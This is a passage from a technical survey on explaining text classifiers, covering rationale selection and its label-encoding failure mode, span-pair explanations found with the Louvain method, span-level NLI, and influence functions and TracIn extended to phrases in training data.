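The first term is the continuity penalty again, known in statistics as the fused lasso. The second, the length term, sorts the marks into increasing order and adds up their absolute differences from $\hat m$, a list of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the marks are 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1. Before weighting, the length term is 0.5 and the continuity term is 1.8. Swapping the first two marks leaves the length term at 0.5 but raises the continuity term to 2.4, because the two high marks are no longer adjacent.

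Shen and colleagues trained versions of their model that kept 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the text. The table shows the version that classified best on each of five ERASER datasets. All scores are F1. The three earlier models are select-and-predict designs that also penalise or limit length.

| Dataset | Text kept | Label: full text | Label: LimitedInk | Label: earlier models | Match with human highlights: LimitedInk | Match with human highlights: earlier models |
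|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.34 | 0.23–0.28 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.07 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.25 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 40% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.39 | 0.41–0.43 |

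This was a clear improvement in accuracy in 2022, but part of it may come from keeping more text. Shen and colleagues note that most earlier work on the film reviews kept 10% to 30%. Beating the full-text classifier on BoolQ means little because that classifier did no better than guessing.

On film reviews, LimitedInk's selections contained half of the tokens that people had marked, but a random half of each review would contain just as many on average. The FEVER result is better evidence that the selections match human highlights, since the selected 40% of the text contained 67% of the marked tokens.

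The continuity penalty seems to help the predictor as well as the reader. Without it, F1 on the film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

### Shorter selections and longer texts

Later systems need less text, at least for judging sentiment. Dai and Goebel's BERT model classified IMDB film reviews with 91.2% accuracy from about 10% of each review, compared with 91.4% from the full input of up to 256 tokens. Smaller networks lost slightly more accuracy. When trained to copy the larger network's selections and predictions, the smaller networks beat full-text classifiers of their own size, with 90.6% against 88.9% in one case. But those full-text classifiers had no larger network to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that selecting words improves accuracy.

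Selection also saves memory on very long texts. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) divides a text into overlapping windows, usually of 256 tokens, and scores every window for every class. In the version the paper uses most, the highest score for a class becomes its logit. The gradient of a maximum depends only on the highest-scoring window, so the system can score all the windows without storing intermediate results, then rerun only the top-scoring window for each class with gradients. Cadigan and colleagues trained it on texts of nearly a million tokens.

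MIL-BERT cut the average error in rating the political bias of news outlets from the previous best of 0.32 to 0.22. It did worse at assigning topics to EU laws, where it scored 69.2 and an ordinary BERT classifier scored 73.1. One or a few passages may not be enough to classify a law with several topics. The score may also have suffered because the 4,271 possible labels forced Cadigan and colleagues to use windows of only 64 tokens. A 256-token window is too long to serve as a precise highlight, so they applied integrated gradients to the selector's score to find the important words in a window.

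### When the selection is a code

The design guarantees that dropped words never reach the predictor, but the selector sees the full text and can encode the label in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a simple case in which the selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. For the restaurant review it would keep "The", and the predictor would return *negative* because the word came from the beginning. The selection is short and unbroken and predicts the label perfectly, so the cost function does not penalize it, even though it is worthless as an explanation.

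The same paper made such codes more likely by giving the selector the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. The table shows a predictor's accuracy on reviews of a beer's appearance when given either the selected words or the remaining words.

| How the words were chosen | Selected words | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
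| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, trained with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that was given the label almost matched the full-text accuracy of 87.1%, but it left more usable evidence in the unselected text than random selection did. Its selections must have conveyed the label by some means other than the strongest evidence.

Codes may also arise without that help. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate network to guess a system's decision from the pattern of marks, without seeing the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on IMDB reviews, where chance is 50%. This does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, because reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places. Even a selection without a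 code would then reveal the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a subtler failure, in which the highlight looks sensible but the selector based its decision on other words. Their invented review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector could treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would return *negative*, and the reader would see a reasonable explanation that omits "Iran", the word that determined the label.

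The selector and predictor can develop a code by accident, even if nothing in the original data links the selected pattern to the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive beer review in which the selector kept only a full stop. If early selections happen to include full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign, and the selector then gets a lower loss for choosing them again.

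Liu and colleagues showed how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. Their selector picked 10% of each review without regard to the label, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training fragments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that codes are a risk than of how often they occur in practice.

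Researchers disagree about what to measure given this problem. Liu and colleagues judge selections mainly by their overlap with human highlights, because a predictor can be accurate with meaningless selections. On hotel reviews about service, for example, a standard system had 97.5% accuracy but an overlap of only 33.5 (F1 out of 100). Dai and Goebel prefer to measure accuracy with selections of a fixed length. They imagine a system that diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital, where highlighting the name would be faithful and useful even though no doctor would mark it. Both objections are sound, because overlap penalises faithful highlights of an artifact and accuracy rewards selections that merely encode the label.

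### Ways to prevent a code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, a third network that predicts the label from the leftover words. Training penalises the selector unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin. The selector therefore has to remove the real evidence from the leftover words. In the table above, this lowered accuracy on the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6% and accuracy on the selected words by 1.7 percentage points. The selector could still pass the main predictor a code along with the real evidence.

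Another remedy, from *FR* (2022), is to have the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. Because the encoder also processes full texts, it is less likely to specialise in meaningless fragments.

Liu and colleagues train an attacker, a network that selects words to make the predictor return the wrong label. If full stops have become a code for *positive*, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give each label a 50% probability on the attacker's selections, which makes the code useless.

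The attacker can also pick genuine praise from a negative review, and training the predictor to ignore praise would be harmful. Liu and colleagues answer that praise is at least as common in positive reviews. Even if praise were equally common in both, the predictor would average targets of 100% and 50% and still call it positive with 75% confidence.

With this training, the attacks succeeded only about half the time, which is close to chance. The overlap with human highlights rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. Adding the attacker to *FR* also raised its score for beer appearance from 50.8 to 57.7. The text experiments all used one random seed, so some of the smaller gains could be random variation.

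These methods target patterns that the selector introduces. If the training data already contain an artifact, a selector that looks for the most predictive words may choose it. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) instead scores a selection by how much removing it changes what the remaining text implies about the label. Removing an artifact should change this no more than removing noise would, as long as the real evidence is still there. This criterion improved the overlap with human highlights by up to 10.4%.

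Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps, *predict-select-verify*. The classifier first decides from the full text, a selector then picks evidence for that decision, and a final check confirms that the evidence alone leads to the same label. Because the decision comes first, the selector cannot pass the label to the classifier in code. Accuracy is also the same as the original classifier's.

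*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) follows a similar order with a single network. The network classifies the full text and, in the same pass, produces a mask for each label using MaRC's formula for connected masks. During training, it also processes the masked text and its complement to test the masks, but it is never trained to classify masked text, so it cannot learn to treat the mask itself as a code for the label. Brinner and Zarrieß report better agreement with human highlights than earlier methods achieved, on both film reviews and scientific abstracts about invasive species.

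Both designs lose the original guarantee because the classifier processes the whole text. Words outside the highlight may have affected the decision, so the highlight needs the same faithfulness tests as a post-hoc one.

### Training on spans that people marked

Developers can also train a classifier on highlights made by people. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this with classifiers that sorted pathology reports by where the cancer started, with 69 possible sites. Specialists had marked the phrases that supported the correct site. These phrases averaged 14 words, in reports of nearly 600. Metzner and colleagues added each phrase to the training data as a separate short example and compared this with adding the same number of further reports. The second network in the table has an extra attention mechanism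 for phrases. Macro-F1 gives every cancer site equal weight, however rare.

| Training data | Standard network: accuracy | Standard network: macro-F1 | Phrase network: accuracy | Phrase network: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Plus 96,679 marked phrases | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Plus 96,679 further reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

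The phrases helped a little, but extra reports helped more. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Their comparison matches the number of examples but not the time needed to produce them. Training on phrases made highlights agree only slightly better with the specialists' marks than training on extra reports did. When they added only 100 to 1,000 phrases for each of ten common sites, overall performance usually fell.

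Metzner and colleagues kept only the phrases that scored above a sufficiency threshold, but this didn't reliably help either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise found that sufficiency does not predict whether human highlights will improve a classifier.

Training can have a much larger effect on the highlights themselves. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on about 20,000 social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. They added a penalty for squared differences between one set of BERT's attention weights and the human marks, and used the most heavily weighted tokens as the highlight. Compared with highlights from ordinary BERT attention, the F1 for matching whole spans rose from 0.13 to 0.54, and for single tokens from 0.50 to 0.65. Accuracy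 hardly changed, from 69.0% to 69.6%.

This is strong evidence that the highlights became more plausible, but not that the classifier relied on them more. Removing the highlighted tokens lowered its confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. BERT has many other sets of attention weights, so one can learn to reproduce human highlights while the rest of the network uses different evidence. The effects on fairness were mixed. The classifier became better at telling hateful posts that mention an identity group from normal posts that don't, but worse at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mention such a group.

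## What is highlighted when a decision depends on two parts of a text?

Some classifiers compare two texts. A fact-checking classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and a natural language inference classifier decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Highlighting a phrase in only one of the texts doesn't show what the classifier compared it with.

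Take this invented pair:

- Claim: The museum is free on Sundays.
- Evidence: The museum charges adults nine euros every day.

The correct label is *refuted*. Highlighting only "free" doesn't show what contradicts it. Highlighting "free", "Sundays", "charges" and "every day" shows all the important words, but not which ones belong together. A span-pair explanation links "free" in the claim to "charges" in the evidence, and "Sundays" to "every day". Both links matter, because the claim could still be true if the evidence said "on weekdays" instead of "every day". Readers can easily match the words themselves in two short sentences, but not in several paragraphs of evidence.

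### Pairs that people marked

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, collected span pairs from people. Their dataset, SpanEx, has 7,071 examples. Of these, 3,865 come from SNLI, an inference collection whose premises are image captions, and 3,206 come from FEVER, a fact-checking collection that uses Wikipedia. Three professional annotators worked on each example. They knew the correct label and looked for pairs of phrases, one from each text, that justified it. They also named the relation between the two phrases:

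| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Both phrases mean the same | "two young children" and "two kids" |
| Antonym | The phrases conflict | "one tan girl" and "a boy" |
| Hypernym | One phrase is more general | "a couple" and "two married people" |

The relations had to fit the label. A contradiction needed at least one antonym pair. For an entailment, everything in the hypothesis had to match something equivalent or more specific in the premise. A neutral example needed a phrase in the hypothesis that was more specific than its match in the premise or had no match.

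Annotators first marked the longest pairs of phrases that had one of these relations, then the shortest pairs inside them. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", one long pair is "are running" and "are walking", and the short pair inside it is "running" and "walking".

The annotators mostly agreed on where the pairs were but not on their exact boundaries. On SNLI, all three annotators marked exactly the same words for only about a quarter of the long pairs. The share rises to 65% when two pairs count as the same if their spans overlap by at least one word in each text. So it would be unreasonable to expect software to reproduce the exact boundaries.

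Ray Choudhury and colleagues then masked the marked pairs to see whether six classifiers relied on them. On SNLI contradictions, masking long antonym pairs had about twice as much effect per token as masking random phrases (0.088 against 0.043), and masking short antonym pairs had a still larger effect (0.215). But on FEVER, masking random phrases mostly had more effect than masking the relevant long pairs, probably because FEVER's long phrases contain many irrelevant words. The long phrases in its antonym pairs average 6.5 tokens.

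### Finding pairs with the Louvain method

Two 20-token texts contain 44,100 possible span pairs, so masking each pair in turn is impractical. Ray Choudhury and colleagues instead look for groups of tokens that the classifier's attention weights link closely:

1. Pick the attention head, one of several parallel sets of attention weights, that contributes most to the decision in the network's last layer.
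2. Build a graph in which every token is a node. Link each token to every token in the other text, using the attention weights as the strengths of the links. Ignore attention within a text.
3. Use the Louvain method to divide the tokens into communities, which are groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Within each community, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans. Pair each span from one text with each span from the other.
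5. Score each pair by adding up the strengths of its links.

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced the Louvain method for networks as large as 118 million web pages. It looks for the division with the highest modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{L_c}{m} - \frac{K_c^2}{4m^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over all communities. $L_c$ is the total strength of the links inside community $c$, and $m$ is the total for the whole graph. $K_c$ is the sum, over the tokens in $c$, of the strengths of each token's links, including those that lead out of the community. The first term is the share of link strength that lies inside the community. The subtracted term is the share expected by chance, so a word with strong links to everything doesn't pull the whole text into one community.

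Suppose the attention weights link the main words of the museum example like this:

| | charges | every | day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **free** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sundays** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each token starts in its own community, which gives a modularity of −0.22. Louvain then moves each token in turn to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most. First, "free" joins "charges", a gain of 0.29. Then "Sundays" joins "day" (0.17), and "every" joins that pair (0.10). No other single move raises modularity, which is now 0.33.

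In the second phase, Louvain treats each community as a single node and tries to merge them. Merging the two communities would reduce modularity to zero, so the algorithm stops. Since "every" and "day" are next to each other in the text, they form one span, leaving two pairs: "free" with "charges", and "Sundays" with "every day".

Blondel and colleagues note that the result can depend on the order in which the method processes the nodes. The order made little difference to modularity in their early tests, but two divisions with similar modularity could still highlight different phrases. The second phase can also merge groups that should stay separate. In a ring of 30 tightly linked groups, the first pass found all 30 and the second pass merged them into pairs. In a text, this could combine two separate reasons into one.

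On SpanEx, classifiers given only the top three pairs kept their original predictions much more often than classifiers given random pairs. However, masking the top three pairs had less effect than masking random ones. The pairs also varied in quality. For one contradiction, the top-ranked pair was "One tan girl" with "a boy", but for another it was "feeling" with "is".

### Single tokens, token pairs and span pairs

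Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared span pairs with simpler highlights. They fine-tuned BERT-base and BART-base on SNLI and FEVER, with test F1 scores from 85 to 89. They scored the importance of single tokens and token pairs using Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, then used the Louvain algorithm to turn each set of token pairs into span pairs. Two networks, two datasets and three scoring methods gave 12 cases for each kind of highlight.

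Three span pairs contain more words than three tokens, which would make a direct comparison unfair. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the tokens in the top span pairs and allowed the other highlights the same number. They measured four properties:

- **Faithfulness** covers comprehensiveness and sufficiency, here measured by whether the predicted label changes when the highlighted tokens are masked or are the only ones left.
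- **Agreement with people** is average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the top-ranked items are ones that people marked.
- **Simulatability** is how much the highlights help a second network predict the classifier's output. It is the gain in F1 over a network that receives the plain text.
- **Complexity** is the entropy of the importance scores. It is low when a few items have most of the importance.

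The first two rows below show the number of cases in which each kind of highlight did best. The other rows show averages of the detailed results, with scores for random highlights in brackets.

| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, cases won | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, cases won | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement on words | 64.9 (68.4) | 73.4 (71.1) | 73.5 (71.0) |
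| Agreement on pairs | – | 21.3 (14.0) | 32.0 (24.5) |
| Simulatability, F1 points gained | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.23 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs do best on most measures, but some of the advantages are small. Span pairs matched the words people marked only slightly better than random spans did. They matched human pairs much better than token pairs did, but random span pairs beat random token pairs by almost the same margin. Most of that lead therefore seems to come from using phrases as units, not from finding the right phrases. Sufficiency was also weak on FEVER, where both kinds of pair did little or no better than random highlights.

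The simulatability result is stronger, and Sun and colleagues count span pairs as best in 9 of the 12 cases. These tests used symbols to mark the highlighted words within the text. When the highlights were placed at the end of the text, span pairs were still best in all six cases with BART but in only two of six with BERT. The tests also used a network as a stand-in for a human reader, and people may not benefit from linked phrases in the same way.

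The complexity scores are a poor measure of readability. They use entropy, which measures how evenly importance is spread over the items, and a pair of ten-word phrases counts as one item, just like a pair of single words.

### Why the readable pairs were less comprehensive

Span pairs agreed with people better than single tokens did, but they never scored highest on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute this conflict to the extra words that make a phrase readable but often contribute nothing to the prediction. Suppose the evidence in the museum example added that the museum closed for good in May. The pair "is free" and "charges adults nine euros" reads well but uses six tokens, and masking it leaves "closed for good", which still refutes the claim. Six single tokens could instead include "free", "charges" and "closed".

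The SpanEx results support this explanation, since masking short antonym pairs had more effect per token than masking long ones, even though people had chosen both. But Sun and colleagues also suspect that the Louvain algorithm limits comprehensiveness. If so, a better way of finding pairs could reduce the conflict without making the pairs harder to read. Sun and colleagues suggest combining span pairs with single tokens.

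They also argue that users may not need comprehensiveness, because people tend to prefer simple explanations with few causes. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to check one verdict, but a developer looking for faults in the classifier would also want to know the second reason.

The conflict has persisted in later work. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) used the Louvain algorithm to find span pairs in a claim and two passages of evidence. A language model labelled each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, a relation that the original method leaves out. The fact-checking model then used the top three pairs to write an explanation of its uncertainty. According to Sun's thesis, forcing the model's attention onto those pairs made the explanations more faithful, but people found them more helpful when the pairs appeared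 only in the prompt. Fragmentary spans may leave out context that readers need.

### A separate decision for each span

One can avoid searching for the important spans afterwards by making the classifier decide on each span separately. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, do this with a system called SLR-NLI. It cuts the hypothesis after each noun phrase and gives BERT the whole premise with one piece of the hypothesis at a time. Each piece gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for contradicting the premise and one for being neutral, meaning that the premise doesn't imply it. Fixed rules then determine the label:

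1. If any span scores above 0.5 for contradiction, the label is *contradiction*.
2. Otherwise, if any span scores above 0.5 for neutral, the label is *neutral*.
3. Otherwise, the label is *entailment*.

For example, a premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard". That is the only neutral span, and it makes the whole hypothesis neutral.

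SNLI has no labels for spans, so Stacey and colleagues apply the rules in reverse during training. One part of the loss is

$$\big(\max_i a_i - y\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the neutral score of span $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a neutral example and 0 for an entailment. This pushes at least one score up in neutral examples and all of them down in entailments. The contradiction scores have a matching term. A contradiction may or may not also contain neutral spans, so the system doesn't train the neutral scores on those examples.

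Judging spans separately can miss how they fit together. If the premise mentions a man in a red hat and a woman in a blue coat, "a man" and "in a blue coat" each match the premise, but "a man in a blue coat" does not. SLR-NLI therefore also scores combinations of neighbouring spans. At first it relied too much on these longer spans. Hiding them in 10% of training examples raised accuracy from 84.75% to 87.91% on spans containing the words people had marked.

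The rules lowered accuracy on SNLI only slightly. SLR-NLI labelled 90.33% of examples correctly, compared with 90.77% for standard BERT and at most 87.8% for earlier systems that used logic. With only 1,000 SNLI training examples, a version that also learned from human highlights did better than BERT on a different inference dataset, scoring 57.1% against BERT's 49.2% on one of that dataset's two test sets.

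In SLR-NLI, the label follows from the span decisions alone, which Louvain pairs do not guarantee. A grammar tool also chooses the basic spans without using the label, so the choice of spans cannot encode the label, as selectors sometimes learn to do. But the network that classifies each span is as opaque as any other, so a highlight can show where it made a mistake but not why. For example, Stacey and colleagues found that it sometimes treated "a man" as implied when the premise mentioned only a tattooed basketball player.

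The system also highlights only the hypothesis. In the museum example, it could mark "is free on Sundays" as the contradiction, but the reader would still have to find "charges" and "every day" in the evidence. The method is unlikely to work well on long hypotheses without changes, so it is better suited to checking short claims than to comparing two long documents.

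## How can a prediction be traced to a span inside a training example?

Every highlighting method covered so far marks the text being classified, but the phrase "forgot the starters" in the opening example came from a training review about a birthday dinner. Justifying that highlight requires estimating how much the review affected the prediction, and how much of that effect would disappear without those three words. Influence functions and a later method, TracIn, estimate the effect of a whole training text. Zhang and colleagues, who built the restaurant-review classifier described earlier, extended both methods to phrases.

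### Influence functions

Let $z$ be a training text with its label, and let $z'$ be the text whose prediction needs explaining, with the label the classifier gave it. $L(z,\theta)$ is the cross-entropy loss on $z$ when the parameters have the values $\theta$. Koh and Liang imagine training the classifier again with a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, on one training text:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[\,\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

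Here $\bar L(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $n$ training examples, and $\arg\min$ gives the parameters that minimize the total. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $\hat\theta$, the parameters of the actual classifier. If the loss on $z'$ falls as $\epsilon$ grows, the training text supports the prediction.

One can calculate the effect of a tiny $\epsilon$ without retraining. Training ideally ends where the average gradient is zero. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ to that gradient, where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The parameters then have to move until the average gradient changes by enough to cancel the addition. The Hessian, $H$, converts a move into a change of gradient. It is a table with one row and one column per parameter, and each entry gives how much the slope along one parameter changes when another parameter grows. A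 small move $\Delta$ changes the average gradient by $H\Delta$, so

$$H\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying this move by the gradient of the loss on $z'$ gives the change in that loss. Per unit of extra weight, the change is

$$\text{IF}(z,z') = -\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A training text that supports the prediction has a negative score, because extra weight on it lowers the loss. Removing the text is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so removal changes the loss by an estimated $-\text{IF}/n$.

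The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction barely changes the losses on those examples, a single text can shift the parameters a long way in that direction.

The derivation assumes that training found the parameters with the lowest average loss and that the loss surface is bowl-shaped. Koh and Liang also tested the method on a small image network that met neither condition, after adding a damping term to correct for downward curves in the surface. The predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured by removing examples and training further. That network had 2,616 parameters, while Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had 12 million trainable parameters.

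### What the Hessian costs

For a model with 12 million parameters, the Hessian has 144 trillion entries, which would fill 576 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take more than $10^{21}$ operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix down. The score needs only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient for the test text, and they approach that product step by step:

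$$v_0 = v, \qquad v_j = v + (I - H)\,v_{j-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. With only one parameter, a Hessian of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer, 2. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a list of numbers, which software can compute about as fast as a gradient. Each step can also use a single random training example instead of the whole training set. The final list can be reused for every training text, so scoring another text takes only its gradient and one multiplication.

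The steps converge only if the curvature is positive and not too large. With a Hessian of −0.5, they give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and keep growing. Zhang and colleagues' calculation diverged, which they attribute to the large number of parameters. To stabilise it, they capped extreme gradients, shrank the running total slightly at every step and made each update small.

The calculation then converged after about 1,000 steps, which took around 20 minutes per test case on one graphics processor. Training each classifier on the same kind of processor had taken under two hours, so explaining six predictions took longer than training. Later methods are much faster. *TRAK*, a 2023 paper, reports scoring whole training examples 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably effective methods on image and language tasks.

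### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training process. Whenever training uses a text $z$, it moves the parameters a small step against the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. For a small step, the change in the loss on $z'$ is roughly its gradient times the move. The resulting fall in loss is

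$$L(z',\theta_t) - L(z',\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. The sum is positive if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

Adding up these products for every step that used $z$ would give its total contribution. But that would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

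$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues call texts with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Influence functions use the opposite signs.

Influence functions and TracIn also score near-duplicate examples differently. Suppose five training reviews complain about forgotten starters in nearly the same words. Removing one would hardly change the classifier, so an influence function should give each review a low score, even if the five together are decisive. TracIn scores each review on the training steps it contributed to.

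The scores depend on the choice of checkpoints. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Early in training the loss fluctuates, and after training converges the gradients are so small that further checkpoints add little. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

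### From a whole text to a phrase

A score for a whole training text doesn't show which part of the text influenced a prediction. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories and looked for opponents of its correct decision that Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, was an office holder. The top three were summaries about a Polish poet, an American pop singer and an Irish musician, all labelled as artists. All three contain the word "politician", because the poet and the singer were also politicians and the musician is the son of one. The shared word is an obvious possible explanation, but scores for whole summaries can't confirm it.

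Koh and Liang had already traced influence to part of a training example, using hospital records instead of text. They removed most of the children from the training data and trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Koh and Liang then used a version of the influence score that measures the effect of changing each entry in a record, and found that the entry marking a patient as a child contributed substantially to the four children's influence.

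That version assumes that an entry can change by a tiny amount, but a word can't. Koh and Liang also give a formula for replacing one training example with another. It moves weight $\epsilon$ from the original to the replacement, so the change can be gradual even though words are discrete. They note that the formula suits text, but they did not test it on text. Zhang and colleagues use it to replace a training example with a copy that has a phrase masked.

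### IF+ and IF++

Let $z_{-s}$ be the training text with span $s$ masked and its label unchanged. Zhang and colleagues define the importance of the span as the resulting rise in loss:

$$\text{imp}(s) = L(z_{-s},\hat\theta) - L(z,\hat\theta)$$

They also call this the fall in the label's logit, but the two are equal only in a special case. If $o_y$ is the logit of label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

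$$L = -o_y + \log\sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The second term comes from the softmax normaliser, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The fall in the logit therefore equals the rise in loss only if masking leaves the normaliser unchanged. For example, if masking a phrase lowers the logits of all three sentiment labels by 1, the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Zhang and colleagues leave the normaliser out of their definition of cross-entropy, but their main formulas use losses and so remain valid with the full cross-entropy loss.

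They then add $\epsilon \times \text{imp}(s)$ to the training objective, which puts extra weight on the masked text and takes the same weight away from the original. Since training minimises the objective, this makes the span less important. By Koh and Liang's formula, the loss on the test text then changes at the rate

$$\text{IF}^+ = \nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z_{-s},\hat\theta)\big)$$

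A positive score means the loss rises as the masked text replaces the original, so the span supported the prediction. The formula resembles the original influence function, but uses the difference between the gradients for the original and masked text instead of the full gradient for the original.

IF+ links a training span to the whole test text. To link it to a test span $t$, such as "not worth the wait", Zhang and colleagues measure how the importance of $t$ changes instead of how the loss changes:

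$$\text{IF}^{++} = \big(\nabla L(z'_{-t},\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z_{-s},\hat\theta)\big)$$

The first bracket is the gradient of the test span's importance. A reader would then see a pair of phrases, such as "forgot the starters" in the training review and "not worth the wait" in the new one. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues derive IF++ with logits instead of losses for the test text. This version can give different scores because masking may also change the normaliser's gradient.

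### TracInF

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the Hessian too, but they object to TracIn's use of old checkpoints. A checkpoint can be far from the final parameters, so its gradients may explain a classifier that no longer exists. In their words, TracIn may be "faithful to the data rather than to the model". Their alternative, TracInF, replaces the checkpoints with slightly altered copies of the final classifier:

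$$\text{TracInF}(z,z') = \sum_i \nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\delta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\hat\theta+\delta_i)$$

Each $\delta_i$ is the small change to the parameters produced by training the final classifier for one more step, on a random batch of training examples with a learning rate of 0.0001. *Explaining Neural Models by Interpretable Sample-Based Explanations* (2022), a patent application for the method, gives the batch size as 100. The method uses three copies of the classifier, each changed by its own $\delta_i$. If the gradients change smoothly as the parameters move, the copies' gradients stay close to those of the final classifier.

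TracInF estimates how much one more small step on the training text would lower the loss on the test text, whereas TracIn estimates what happened during training. That fits the aim of explaining the final parameters, but a text can score highly without having contributed much to them. Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final model may give noisy results, because the gradients are tiny by then. All three copies are a single step from the final model, so they don't avoid this problem.

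The formula also doesn't match how Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers. The product of two gradients estimates the effect of a plain gradient step, but they used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. Garima and colleagues say that the formula should change for other training procedures.

### TracIn+ and TracIn++

The span versions use the same substitution as before. TracIn+ scores a training span against the whole test text:

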